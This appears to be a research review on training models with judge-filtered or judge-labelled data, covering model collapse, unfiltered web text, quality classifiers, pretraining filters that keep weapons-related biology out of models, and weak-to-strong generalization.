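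With repeated retraining, the model's error converges to the judge's bias, the distance between $\theta_c$ and the truth. Retraining therefore helps in the long run if the judge's bias is smaller than the model's initial error, and otherwise leaves the model worse off. In the example above, a model that started at 10.5 would end up twice as far from the truth. A stricter judge makes the model converge to $\theta_c$ faster.

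The proof assumes that every round after the first uses only generated data, that the judge is fixed, and that the developers choose inputs that separate the parameters neatly. Mixing the real data back in each round would presumably stop the model from converging fully to the judge. Yi and colleagues find that the error changes smoothly with the judge's bias, whereas Feng and colleagues find a sudden switch from success to failure. The smooth change seems closer to how real models behave.

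They also find that when a judge rejects values only for being too high, the accepted range has no centre and the estimates drift downwards forever. By analogy, a judge that rejects answers for being too short, but never for being too long, could make a model's answers longer every round.

The team also repeatedly retrained a small generator of handwritten digits that had initially been trained on only 500 real images. The judge, trained on 60,000 real images, kept the most realistic tenth of the generated ones. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, not far from the 17.56 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a judge, quality collapsed. With judges trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined, as the theory predicts.

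Their language experiment is less informative about bias, because the judge compared the model's news summaries with human ones and so had no obvious bias to pass on. The model, which had 135 million parameters, improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Unfiltered retraining didn't cause a collapse either, and the score fluctuated around its starting level.

More rounds won't necessarily remove errors the judge can't detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides a model's errors into those a fixed verifier can detect and those it can't. In its mathematical model, corrections to the detectable errors may generalise and fix some of the hidden ones. But training on everything the verifier accepts turns the remaining hidden errors into training labels, which reinforces them.

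A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment can support several rounds of improvement. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games and kept for training those that started without errors in a game engine. Over three rounds, the share of its games that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game it hadn't trained on. A looser check, which accepted 887 of 888 games although only 73 of them started without errors, produced no gain in the first round. Starting without errors doesn't make a game good, but the number of working games that matched their brief also rose, from 5 to 14 in every 100, according to a separate judge not used in training.

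## How the learner's size changes what filtering is worth

The breakdown point depends on the judge and the generator but not on the learner, yet experiments with web text suggest that bad data harms some learners more than others. A small model does better when a filter has removed the junk, but a large model with enough training can do better on the raw text. Filters that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model may be less effective when the learner is more capable, because it may pick up that knowledge from the few documents the filter missed.

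### Training on unfiltered web text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked how good a model can get from a fixed pool of text with unlimited compute. Most filtering experiments instead fix the number of training tokens, so every junk page takes the place of a better one. When text is the constraint, the model has already seen the better pages many times, so a junk page helps if the model learns more from it than from seeing a better page again.

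They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
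| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates, that a quality classifier scores highly | 2.1% |

They trained learners of several sizes on each version and on the whole sample, repeating the text as needed. The main measure was average loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

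Learners with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger learners reached that point sooner. After 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, the 15-million-parameter learner still did worse on the unfiltered text than on the first four filtered versions, and it showed no sign of catching up. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but roughly similar.

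Of the five filters, only DCLM-Baseline includes a quality judge of the kind this report is mostly about. It kept just 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters, so the comparison was uneven. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times what the filter had kept. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the learner was large enough and trained for long enough.

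The comparison with the English filter is perhaps the most surprising. The filter presumably removed mostly text in other languages, yet including that text improved the larger learners' predictions on the English test collections. The learners may have transferred some knowledge between languages, or the extra text may have kept them from memorising the English pages.

### Shuffled and random text

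Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the sample. Some was random strings of letters, which contain nothing worth learning, and the rest was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

The smallest learner got worse with any amount of either random strings or shuffled pages. For larger learners, the harm from random strings mostly disappeared with enough training, and shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter learner did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered ordinary pages eight to one. At that ratio, it was still improving when training stopped.

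Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris". The pages were also new, so they gave the learner information that the original sample lacked.

The benefit from the shuffled text depended on the learner identifying which kind of page it was processing. The benefit disappeared on the first word of a page, where the learner had no clue to the page's type. A few words later, it could usually identify the type and adjust its predictions.

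Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle good and bad text separately, whereas a small one has to share its parameters between them. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. The data come from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and the model's rank $r$ limits how many independent patterns it can learn. With unlimited data, the lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

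$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \dots$ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if it occurs more often.

Suppose two useful patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, and a junk pattern has a strength of 2. A model with room for two patterns learns the stronger useful pattern and the junk. If a filter removes the junk, the model learns both useful patterns. A model with room for three learns all of them without the filter, so the filter doesn't help it.

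This reproduces the experimental results but doesn't show that transformers work this way. The proof also assumes that the model can always tell junk from useful text by looking at the input.

### Text that is false

A false statement breaks that assumption. If half the pages that name the capital of France give it as Copenhagen, the model can't determine from the question which answer is correct, and extra parameters don't help.

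Mohri and colleagues model this case by treating a large, well-trained learner as taking a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let $q$ be the share of that vote for the right answer. As with the breakdown point, let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the fractions of right and wrong examples that the filter keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the question by

$$-\ln\!\left(q+(1-q)\,\frac{\psi}{\phi}\right).$$

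A judge that keeps wrong examples half as often as right ones lowers the loss by 0.29 if the vote is evenly split between right and wrong, but by only 0.05 if 90% of the vote is right. If the judge keeps wrong examples more often than right ones, filtering makes the learner worse. This can happen on some subjects even if the judge is good on average, such as when a very strict filter discards nearly every correct page about an obscure topic.

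To estimate how common false text is, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The other three subjects had even fewer contradictions relative to support. Taken at face value, the medical genetics figures give a $q$ of about 0.92, so a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.08.

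The team chose these academic subjects because their questions contain rare keywords. People probably publish fewer falsehoods about medical genetics than about diets or elections, so the check provides little evidence about the subjects where a fact-checking judge would be most useful.

### How much compute it would take

A 670-million-token sample is tiny, and unfiltered text takes longer to gain an advantage in larger pools. For a 1-billion-parameter learner, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. The largest pool therefore required about 150 times as much training as the smallest, despite being only 15 times larger. For an 80-million-parameter learner, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool. Larger learners, up to 7 billion parameters,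 needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. They estimated the crossover twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both times they got a figure near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. With four passes, a model trained with that much compute would have about 170 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

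The projection is only a rough guide, since the real pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one they tested, and some of the crossover points behind it were themselves extrapolated. It also concerns only RefinedWeb, and a better filter might stay ahead for longer. The experiments left out several things that could change the result:

- The learners had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards, so nobody knows whether the advantage would survive those stages.
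- None of them was a mixture-of-experts model like Beam.
- The web pages date from before 2023, when much less of the web was AI-generated.
- Developers can now produce synthetic text when they run out of good pages, which would postpone the crossover or perhaps prevent it.

For now, compute is still the tighter constraint and filtering is worthwhile, but the result changes which of a judge's mistakes matter most. In the programming experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, accepting wrong solutions did far more harm than rejecting right ones, because the model could always generate more. Nearly the reverse is true for a large learner that is running out of web text, because it can tolerate some junk but can't replace a useful page the judge rejects.

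### Matching the threshold to the compute

The best filtering threshold may become looser well before a developer should stop filtering. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* showed this in 2024 with models that match images to captions. A popular filter kept the best-matched 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an average score over 18 tasks that was 7.5 points higher than the unfiltered data gave. Beyond about 450 million examples, when each filtered pair had been seen more than 30 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

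Intermediate thresholds followed the same pattern. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed.

The paper explains this with a half-life. If $b$ measures how quickly a group of examples reduces the error when the model first sees them, then after $k$ earlier viewings it falls to

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

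where $\tau$ is the half-life. Suppose good examples start out twice as useful as mediocre ones and have a half-life of three viewings. On the fourth viewing, a good example is worth only as much as a mediocre one that the model has never seen, and after that the developer should loosen the filter.

The exact numbers won't carry over to language models, which usually see their data only a few times. This explanation also depends only on repetition, but Mohri and colleagues found that the learner's size matters too. Still, this explanation and the crossing scaling curves described earlier are good reasons for developers not to copy a threshold from a much smaller training run.

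### What quality classifiers select

If large learners can benefit from text that quality classifiers reject, it helps to know what those classifiers select. Nait Saada and colleagues investigated why strict filtering improved their learners' benchmark scores but often made the learners worse at predicting the trusted collection that guided the filter.

Their explanation starts from the score that an ideal classifier, trained to tell trusted pages from ordinary web pages, would give a page $x$:

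$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two $p$'s are how common such a page is in each collection. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4 in every million trusted pages and 4 in every million web pages. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up only 1 in every million trusted pages but 0.1 in every million web pages, and it scores 0.91. The classifier prefers the second kind even though the first is four times as typical of the trusted collection. It rewards a page for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for being like the trusted text.

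A strict filter therefore selects text that resembles only the part of the trusted collection least like ordinary web text. To check this, the team divided one trusted collection into ten parts by the classifier's scores. As the filter got stricter, learners predicted the highest-scoring part better and the lowest-scoring part much worse. The average loss over all ten parts fell at first and then rose.

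Benchmark scores improved anyway because the highest-scoring tenth of the collection was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that tenth alone improved its score on easy school science questions, while fine-tuning it on the whole collection did not. By contrast, when a method selected web pages to match a full, general-purpose trusted collection, the learner predicted that collection better but did worse on the benchmark. So part of what people call data quality here is similarity to the benchmark questions.

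In another experiment, the team took the fifth of the web text that most resembled a trusted collection and used it as a new, much larger trusted collection. Training a model on this new collection gave an accuracy of 50.1%. The team also used the collection to train a second classifier, and a model trained on only the top 1% of web text, as ranked by that classifier, reached 53.8%. The team found it striking that the filtered text beat the trusted text it was meant to imitate. The result is less surprising given that the second filter was much stricter than the first, and stricter filters had usually raised benchmark scores in the team's other experiments.

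Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to use these classifiers to remove bad data at scale instead of looking for a tiny "golden" subset. Their benchmark results alone would favor stricter filtering, but they always kept enough text to train without repeating any, and most of their learners had 350 million parameters. The advice fits well with the results on unfiltered text if the learner is larger and would have to repeat the golden subset many times.

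They also tested whether training on clean data can make a model better even at predicting dirty data. They scrambled the words in different shares of their documents and found that learners trained on less scrambled text often predicted heavily scrambled text better than learners trained on it directly. With perfect training this couldn't happen, so the clean text must have made learning easier. The effect weakened with more training tokens, which may be another reason filtering matters less in long training runs.

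### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Some filters remove text to keep a model from learning what it contains. For example, a developer might want a model that knows biology but not how to make a biological weapon. A learner that makes good use of poor data is a disadvantage here, because it can learn more from the hazardous documents the filter misses. If the raw data contain 100,000 such documents and the filter catches 98%, the learner still trains on 2,000.

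O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from papers on risky areas of biology. It flagged documents containing at least two.
2. ModernBERT-Large, a model with 395 million parameters that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

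On test documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. The classifier was meant to keep the harmless documents among those flagged, but the team still set it cautiously, to remove any document with a passage it scored as having more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

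The table gives accuracy on questions about risky biology, where guessing gets 25%, and on MMLU. In the multiple-choice version, the team gave the model all four answers together. In the other version, they gave it each answer separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

| Filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, separate answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
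| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when answers were scored separately. They stayed well above chance on multiple choice, possibly because they had learned general tricks for such tests. Filtering lowered MMLU scores by one or two points, and using the classifier recovered some of the loss. The filtered models also resisted learning the material through fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. But they could use hazardous information in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

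*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, did best on test documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A fine-tuned classifier much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.94 and needed far less compute, so the team used it to scan the whole corpus.

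Chen and colleagues combined Sonnet with the small classifier, but the resulting filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge. They suggest that real web pages were too different from the synthetic test documents. They also suspect that a prompt can't convey a subtle idea of harm as well as labelled examples can.

Filtering with the small classifier alone cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance did not drop significantly on general knowledge, science, code, prose or maths, though the maths results were noisy. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a little over 40% of the advantage on multiple choice, but the two teams used different models and questions.

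Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with the learner's size, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their two classifiers used a model with 224 million parameters. The one that removed whole documents had an F1 of 0.94, and the one that removed individual tokens had an F1 of 0.89.

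Filtering had a larger effect on larger learners, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion, a learner trained on filtered documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 30 times less compute. With token filtering, the difference in compute was over 7,000 times. Larger filtered learners were still better at medicine than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with size than unfiltered learners did. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no effect on less related subjects.

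When the team flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it flagged nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large learner helps here because it can learn the other subjects from whatever text remains, but such aggressive filtering still made the learners somewhat worse at everything.

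In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering less durable. They removed the most medical 20% of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. Loss on general text fell slightly, but loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as loss on medical ones. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers then lowered the model's loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level. This seems to conflict with the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found over 300 million tokens. One likely reason is that predicting medical papers depends partly on their style, which a model can learn quickly, whereas answering questions requires specific facts.

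None of these experiments shows what a frontier model would do with the documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples. They point out that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A topic classifier can also miss text that contributes to a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject.

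The small classifiers in this work relied on labels from experts or from much larger models. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and they note that such labeling models become harder to find as learners grow. A developer training the most capable model yet would have to rely on labels from a weaker model.

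## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A judge that supplies labels has more influence on the learner than one that only filters examples from another source, because training pushes the learner to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes.

Suppose a judge is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If it only picks which questions an expert should answer, as in the car-camera experiment by Kolossov and colleagues, every label the learner sees is still right. If it answers the questions itself, 300 of the labels are wrong, and a learner that imitated it perfectly would also be right 70% of the time. One might therefore expect a weak judge to put a ceiling on the learner, but learners often do better than the models that labelled their data. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. (They usually call the judge a teacher or supervisor and the learner a student.)

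### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment needs three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and had it label new examples. This was the weak judge.
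2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the weak judge's labels. This was the learner.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner} - \text{weak judge}}{\text{large model with true labels} - \text{weak judge}}$$

If the judge scores 60%, the learner 75% and the large model trained on true labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the learner is no better than its judge, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as true ones. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the judge and the large model trained on true labels is small. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, but a difference of one point may be noise.

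The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets (on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects), chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak judges, often above 0.5 for the largest learners | Rewarding the learner for confidence in its own predictions |
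| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest judges, above 0.4 when judge and learner were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the learner on the text of the responses, without the preference labels |

The confidence method adds a term to the loss that strengthens the learner's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest judge and the largest learner, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With small learners, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A different method was used for chess, in which the weak judge labelled data for a slightly larger model, which labelled data for a larger one, and so on. The chess method barely helped on language tasks and didn't help with preferences.

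The results were worst for predicting preferences, the task closest to what developers use model judges for. Burns and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. A pretrained model may already be able to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so the labels only need to indicate the task. But it may have to learn a particular group of annotators' preferences from the labels themselves.

The language results seem to depend on what the stronger model had learned in pretraining. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning on true labels, so the labels mostly served to specify the task. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic, since the pretraining text contained examples of people doing similar tasks. In an experiment with images, though, a model pretrained without labels still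 did much better than AlexNet, the 2012 network that labelled its training data.

The experiments show how far a learner can surpass a small, weak judge that was itself trained on true labels. This setting is easier than one with no reliable labels at all.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has found that good results are harder to get than the language tasks suggested. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, tried several changes to the training method, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

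In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the judge and Qwen3-4B-Base as the learner. The three tasks were choosing the better chat response, checking maths answers and checking code. Most established methods had a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods on the chat task, and the best reached 0.23.

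The team then gave the chat task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 combined hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so true labels guided the search even though the learner never trained on them. The method's results on other tasks are better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the learner worse on code.

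Several of the successful methods used the learner to check the judge's labels. One kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the untrained learner's internal representations, for instance because examples with similar representations had the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, partly from the answer the learner would have given by itself, and trained on the corrected labels.

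The second of these methods didn't transfer to production. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the responses were too faint to correct the labels with. The team suspects that it asked for those preferences in too simple a way. (Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but the technical account lists others with a higher PGR.)

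Results are more encouraging when the judge is only slightly weaker. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, saved partway through reinforcement learning, to teach maths to Qwen3-8B-Base. Its new training method reached high scores much earlier than the baselines on all four benchmarks. The learner was only twice the size of its judge, which is a much easier case than a learner eight times the size and two generations newer.

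### Why the learner can beat its labels

The learner can become more accurate than the judge by not copying some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the learner agrees with it on 95% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The learner is then right on 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%, of questions. It agrees with the judge on 84.5% of all questions, including some the judge gets wrong, but it avoids enough of the judge's errors to be more accurate overall.

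Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all three tasks. They also found that larger learners copied fewer of the judge's errors than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to memorise them. A small model's mistakes probably don't fit any pattern a large model has already learned. The large model already has a good internal representation of, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, and connecting the labels to that representation takes much less training than learning all the cases the small model gets wrong.

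A straight line fitted to four points shows the same effect exactly. The judge's labels have two faults: they are all 0.5 too high, and they also wobble around the truth by 1. The learner can only draw straight lines, and it fits the best one to the judge's labels:

| Input | Truth | Judge's label | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
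| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The learner copies the judge's shift in full but can't reproduce the wobble, so its only error is the shift. The judge's mean squared error is 1.25 and the learner's is 0.25. The difference of 1 exactly equals the misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the learner's predictions and the judge's labels.

The learner here is "strong" only in that it can easily express the truth but not the judge's errors. A learner flexible enough to fit a curve through all four points would have copied every label, including the wrong ones.

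The general result, which Charikar and colleagues first proved in 2024 for squared error, is an inequality:

$$\text{learner's error} \;\le\; \text{judge's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

The residual $\epsilon$ is zero in the example. The early versions need several conditions:

- The set of functions the learner can choose from is convex, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the set.
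- The truth is in that set, or very close to it.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the judge's labels.

Straight lines satisfy the first condition, but typical neural-network classifiers don't. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the first two conditions by averaging over the randomness in training both models. They also worked out the residual, which the earlier proofs had left vague. For squared error it is

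$$\epsilon = 2\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g-s\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-\bar w\|^2},$$

where $g$ is the truth, $s$ is the learner's prediction and $\bar w$ is the average prediction of all the weak judges that could have led to that learner. The residual is small if the learner ends up close to this average judge, whose random errors have mostly cancelled. In one regression example, making the learner large enough brings the residual to zero while the misfit stays positive, so the learner is sure to beat its judge on average.

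A large misfit alone isn't evidence of success, because a learner that ignored the labels and guessed would also have one, along with a large residual. A developer who has only weak labels can't calculate the residual, which depends on the truth, so the inequality is more useful as an explanation than as a test.

Xu, Yao and colleagues show that confident learners benefit more, which is consistent with the success of the confidence term on language tasks. They also recommend mixing the usual loss with a reversed version that gives less weight to labels the judge was unsure about, which consistently improved the learners in their experiments. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the judge should be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

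### When more weak labels hurt

More data is almost always better when the labels are true, but a learner trained on a weak judge's labels may eventually copy the judge's mistakes as well, as it did in the filtering simulations by Feng and colleagues.

Burns and colleagues found that when the judge was much weaker than the learner, the learner's true accuracy on preferences often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Finding that peak requires true labels, though. Stopping when the learner best matched held-out weak labels recovered only about a third of the benefit.

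*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that something similar happens in a small neural network with plenty of data. The judge can recognise only easy features, such as a dog's face, while the learner can also recognise harder ones, such as its tail. Early in training, the learner learns both kinds from images that contain both, and its error on new images falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with many of the judge's labels. In experiments, training the learner until it fitted every label brought its error back up to about the judge's level.

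*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the judge and the learner are the same kind of model and both are free to fit their data completely. The learner can beat the judge, but only if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, the learner learns too little of the true relationship. With too many, it becomes an exact copy of the judge. If the model has 1,000 parameters, for example, 1,000 labelled inputs are enough to work out all of the judge's parameters. Depending on the noise and the data, there can be two separate ranges that work, with a range between them where the learner doesn't beat the judge.

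When the learner has more features than the judge, the result depends on what limits the learner. If the number of labels limits it, the same intermediate range applies. If the number of features limits it, more labels help, but the learner beats the judge only above a certain size. A large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi, found the same decline in language models. Past some number of labels, the learner's advantage over the judge shrank towards zero, even when the learner was much more capable.

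More labels are less dangerous when something stops the learner from copying them too closely. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied learners with a penalty on large parameters, which keeps them from fitting every detail, in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. They asked whether the learner's error can fall at a faster rate than the judge's as data increase, rather than just being lower by a constant factor. For example, if the judge's error is $n^{-0.25}$ after $n$ examples and the learner's is $n^{-0.5}$, the learner's error is 10 times smaller at 10,000 examples and 100 times smaller at 100 million.

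The answer depends on how well somebody tuned the judge:

- If the judge's settings are the best possible, the learner can't improve the rate.
- If they aren't, and most of the judge's error comes from fitting noise, the learner can always improve it with the right size and penalty.
- If they aren't, and most of the error comes from the judge being too simple or too restrained, the learner can improve the rate only in some cases.

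The learner's error can sometimes shrink at the best possible rate even when the judge's error doesn't shrink with more data. This happens because an overfitted judge's labels still contain the true signal, mixed with noise that a well-tuned learner can average out. In these cases the learner is partly correcting for the judge's poor training, so a developer could get some of the same benefit by training the judge better. These results come from a simple model in which only the last layer learns, so the exact rates won't apply to language models.

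### Accuracy and value

If the learner copies some of the judge's errors and filters out others, the most accurate judge may not be the best one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works this out for squared error and learners that are linear in the labels, such as a linear model trained on top of a frozen network. In the simplest case, the learner copies the part of the judge's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The learner's error is then the copied part plus the error it would make with perfect labels.

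They give an example of two worlds in which the judges look equally good:

| Squared error | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error that the learner filters out | 4 | 1 |
| Judge's error that the learner copies | 1 | 4 |
| Judge's total error | 5 | 5 |
| Learner's error with perfect labels | 2 | 2 |
| Learner's error with the judge's labels | 3 | 6 |

Training on the weak labels clearly helps in the first case, where the judge's errors are mostly random, and hurts in the second, where they mostly lean in the same direction.

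When a developer combines several judges, the standard approach gives the most weight to the most accurate ones. Li and Cai prove that the error that comes from the labels can be arbitrarily larger with this weighting than with the best one. The standard approach fails when one judge makes large errors that the learner would have filtered out anyway. It gives that judge almost no weight, although the learner should rely on it.

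Unlabelled data can't show whether training on a judge's labels will help or harm. In another example, the judges give the same labels in two scenarios, and the learners trained on them make the same predictions, but the true labels differ. In the first scenario, the first judge has an error of 3.25 and its learner 4.25, so training on its labels does harm. In the second, their errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training helps. A method that never sees a true label has to make the same decision in both scenarios, so it can't do better than a coin toss. Comparing the judges with one another doesn't help either if they share mistakes.

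A few trusted labels can solve it. The developer doesn't have to learn the whole task from them, only how the candidate learners compare, and with $m$ judges there are at most $m-1$ independent differences to estimate. If $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of a trusted label, $n$ trusted labels keep the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights below

$$\frac{v^2\,(m-1)}{n}.$$

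With five judges, 400 trusted labels and $v^2 = 1$, this quantity is 0.01, regardless of how many parameters the learner has. Weak judges combined with a few trusted labels can also beat any method that uses only the trusted labels, provided the task is complex relative to the number of trusted labels and some combination of the judges captures most of it.

The theory has fairly severe limits. Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear, most judges of text don't give labels with a squared error, and all the experiments are simulations. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy fails to predict value in practice. The general advice still seems sound: a developer with a small budget for expert labels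 should spend part of it on testing the trained learners, rather than all of it on measuring the judges' accuracy.

### How well the judge suits the learner

Some evidence from language models suggests that the pairing of judge and learner matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes are after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Learners gained more from a weak judge's labels when the two models' mistakes were less similar, presumably because each had learned things the other hadn't. The study also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve, which would make suitable judges harder to find.

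Similarity can be an advantage when the other model writes whole responses for the learner to imitate. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same requests, then fine-tuned small base models on each set of answers. These are some results for a 4-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over two tests in which a GPT model compares chat responses:

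| Model that wrote the answers | Learner's average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was a better source of training answers than the 27-billion-parameter one for almost every learner, and Llama-3.1 70B was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. Learners also did relatively well with answers from their own model family. Xu, Jiang and colleagues compare a large model's answers to a university textbook in a primary school. They predict a source's usefulness by combining the quality of its answers with the learner's loss on them before training, and this worked better than almost all the other measures they tested.

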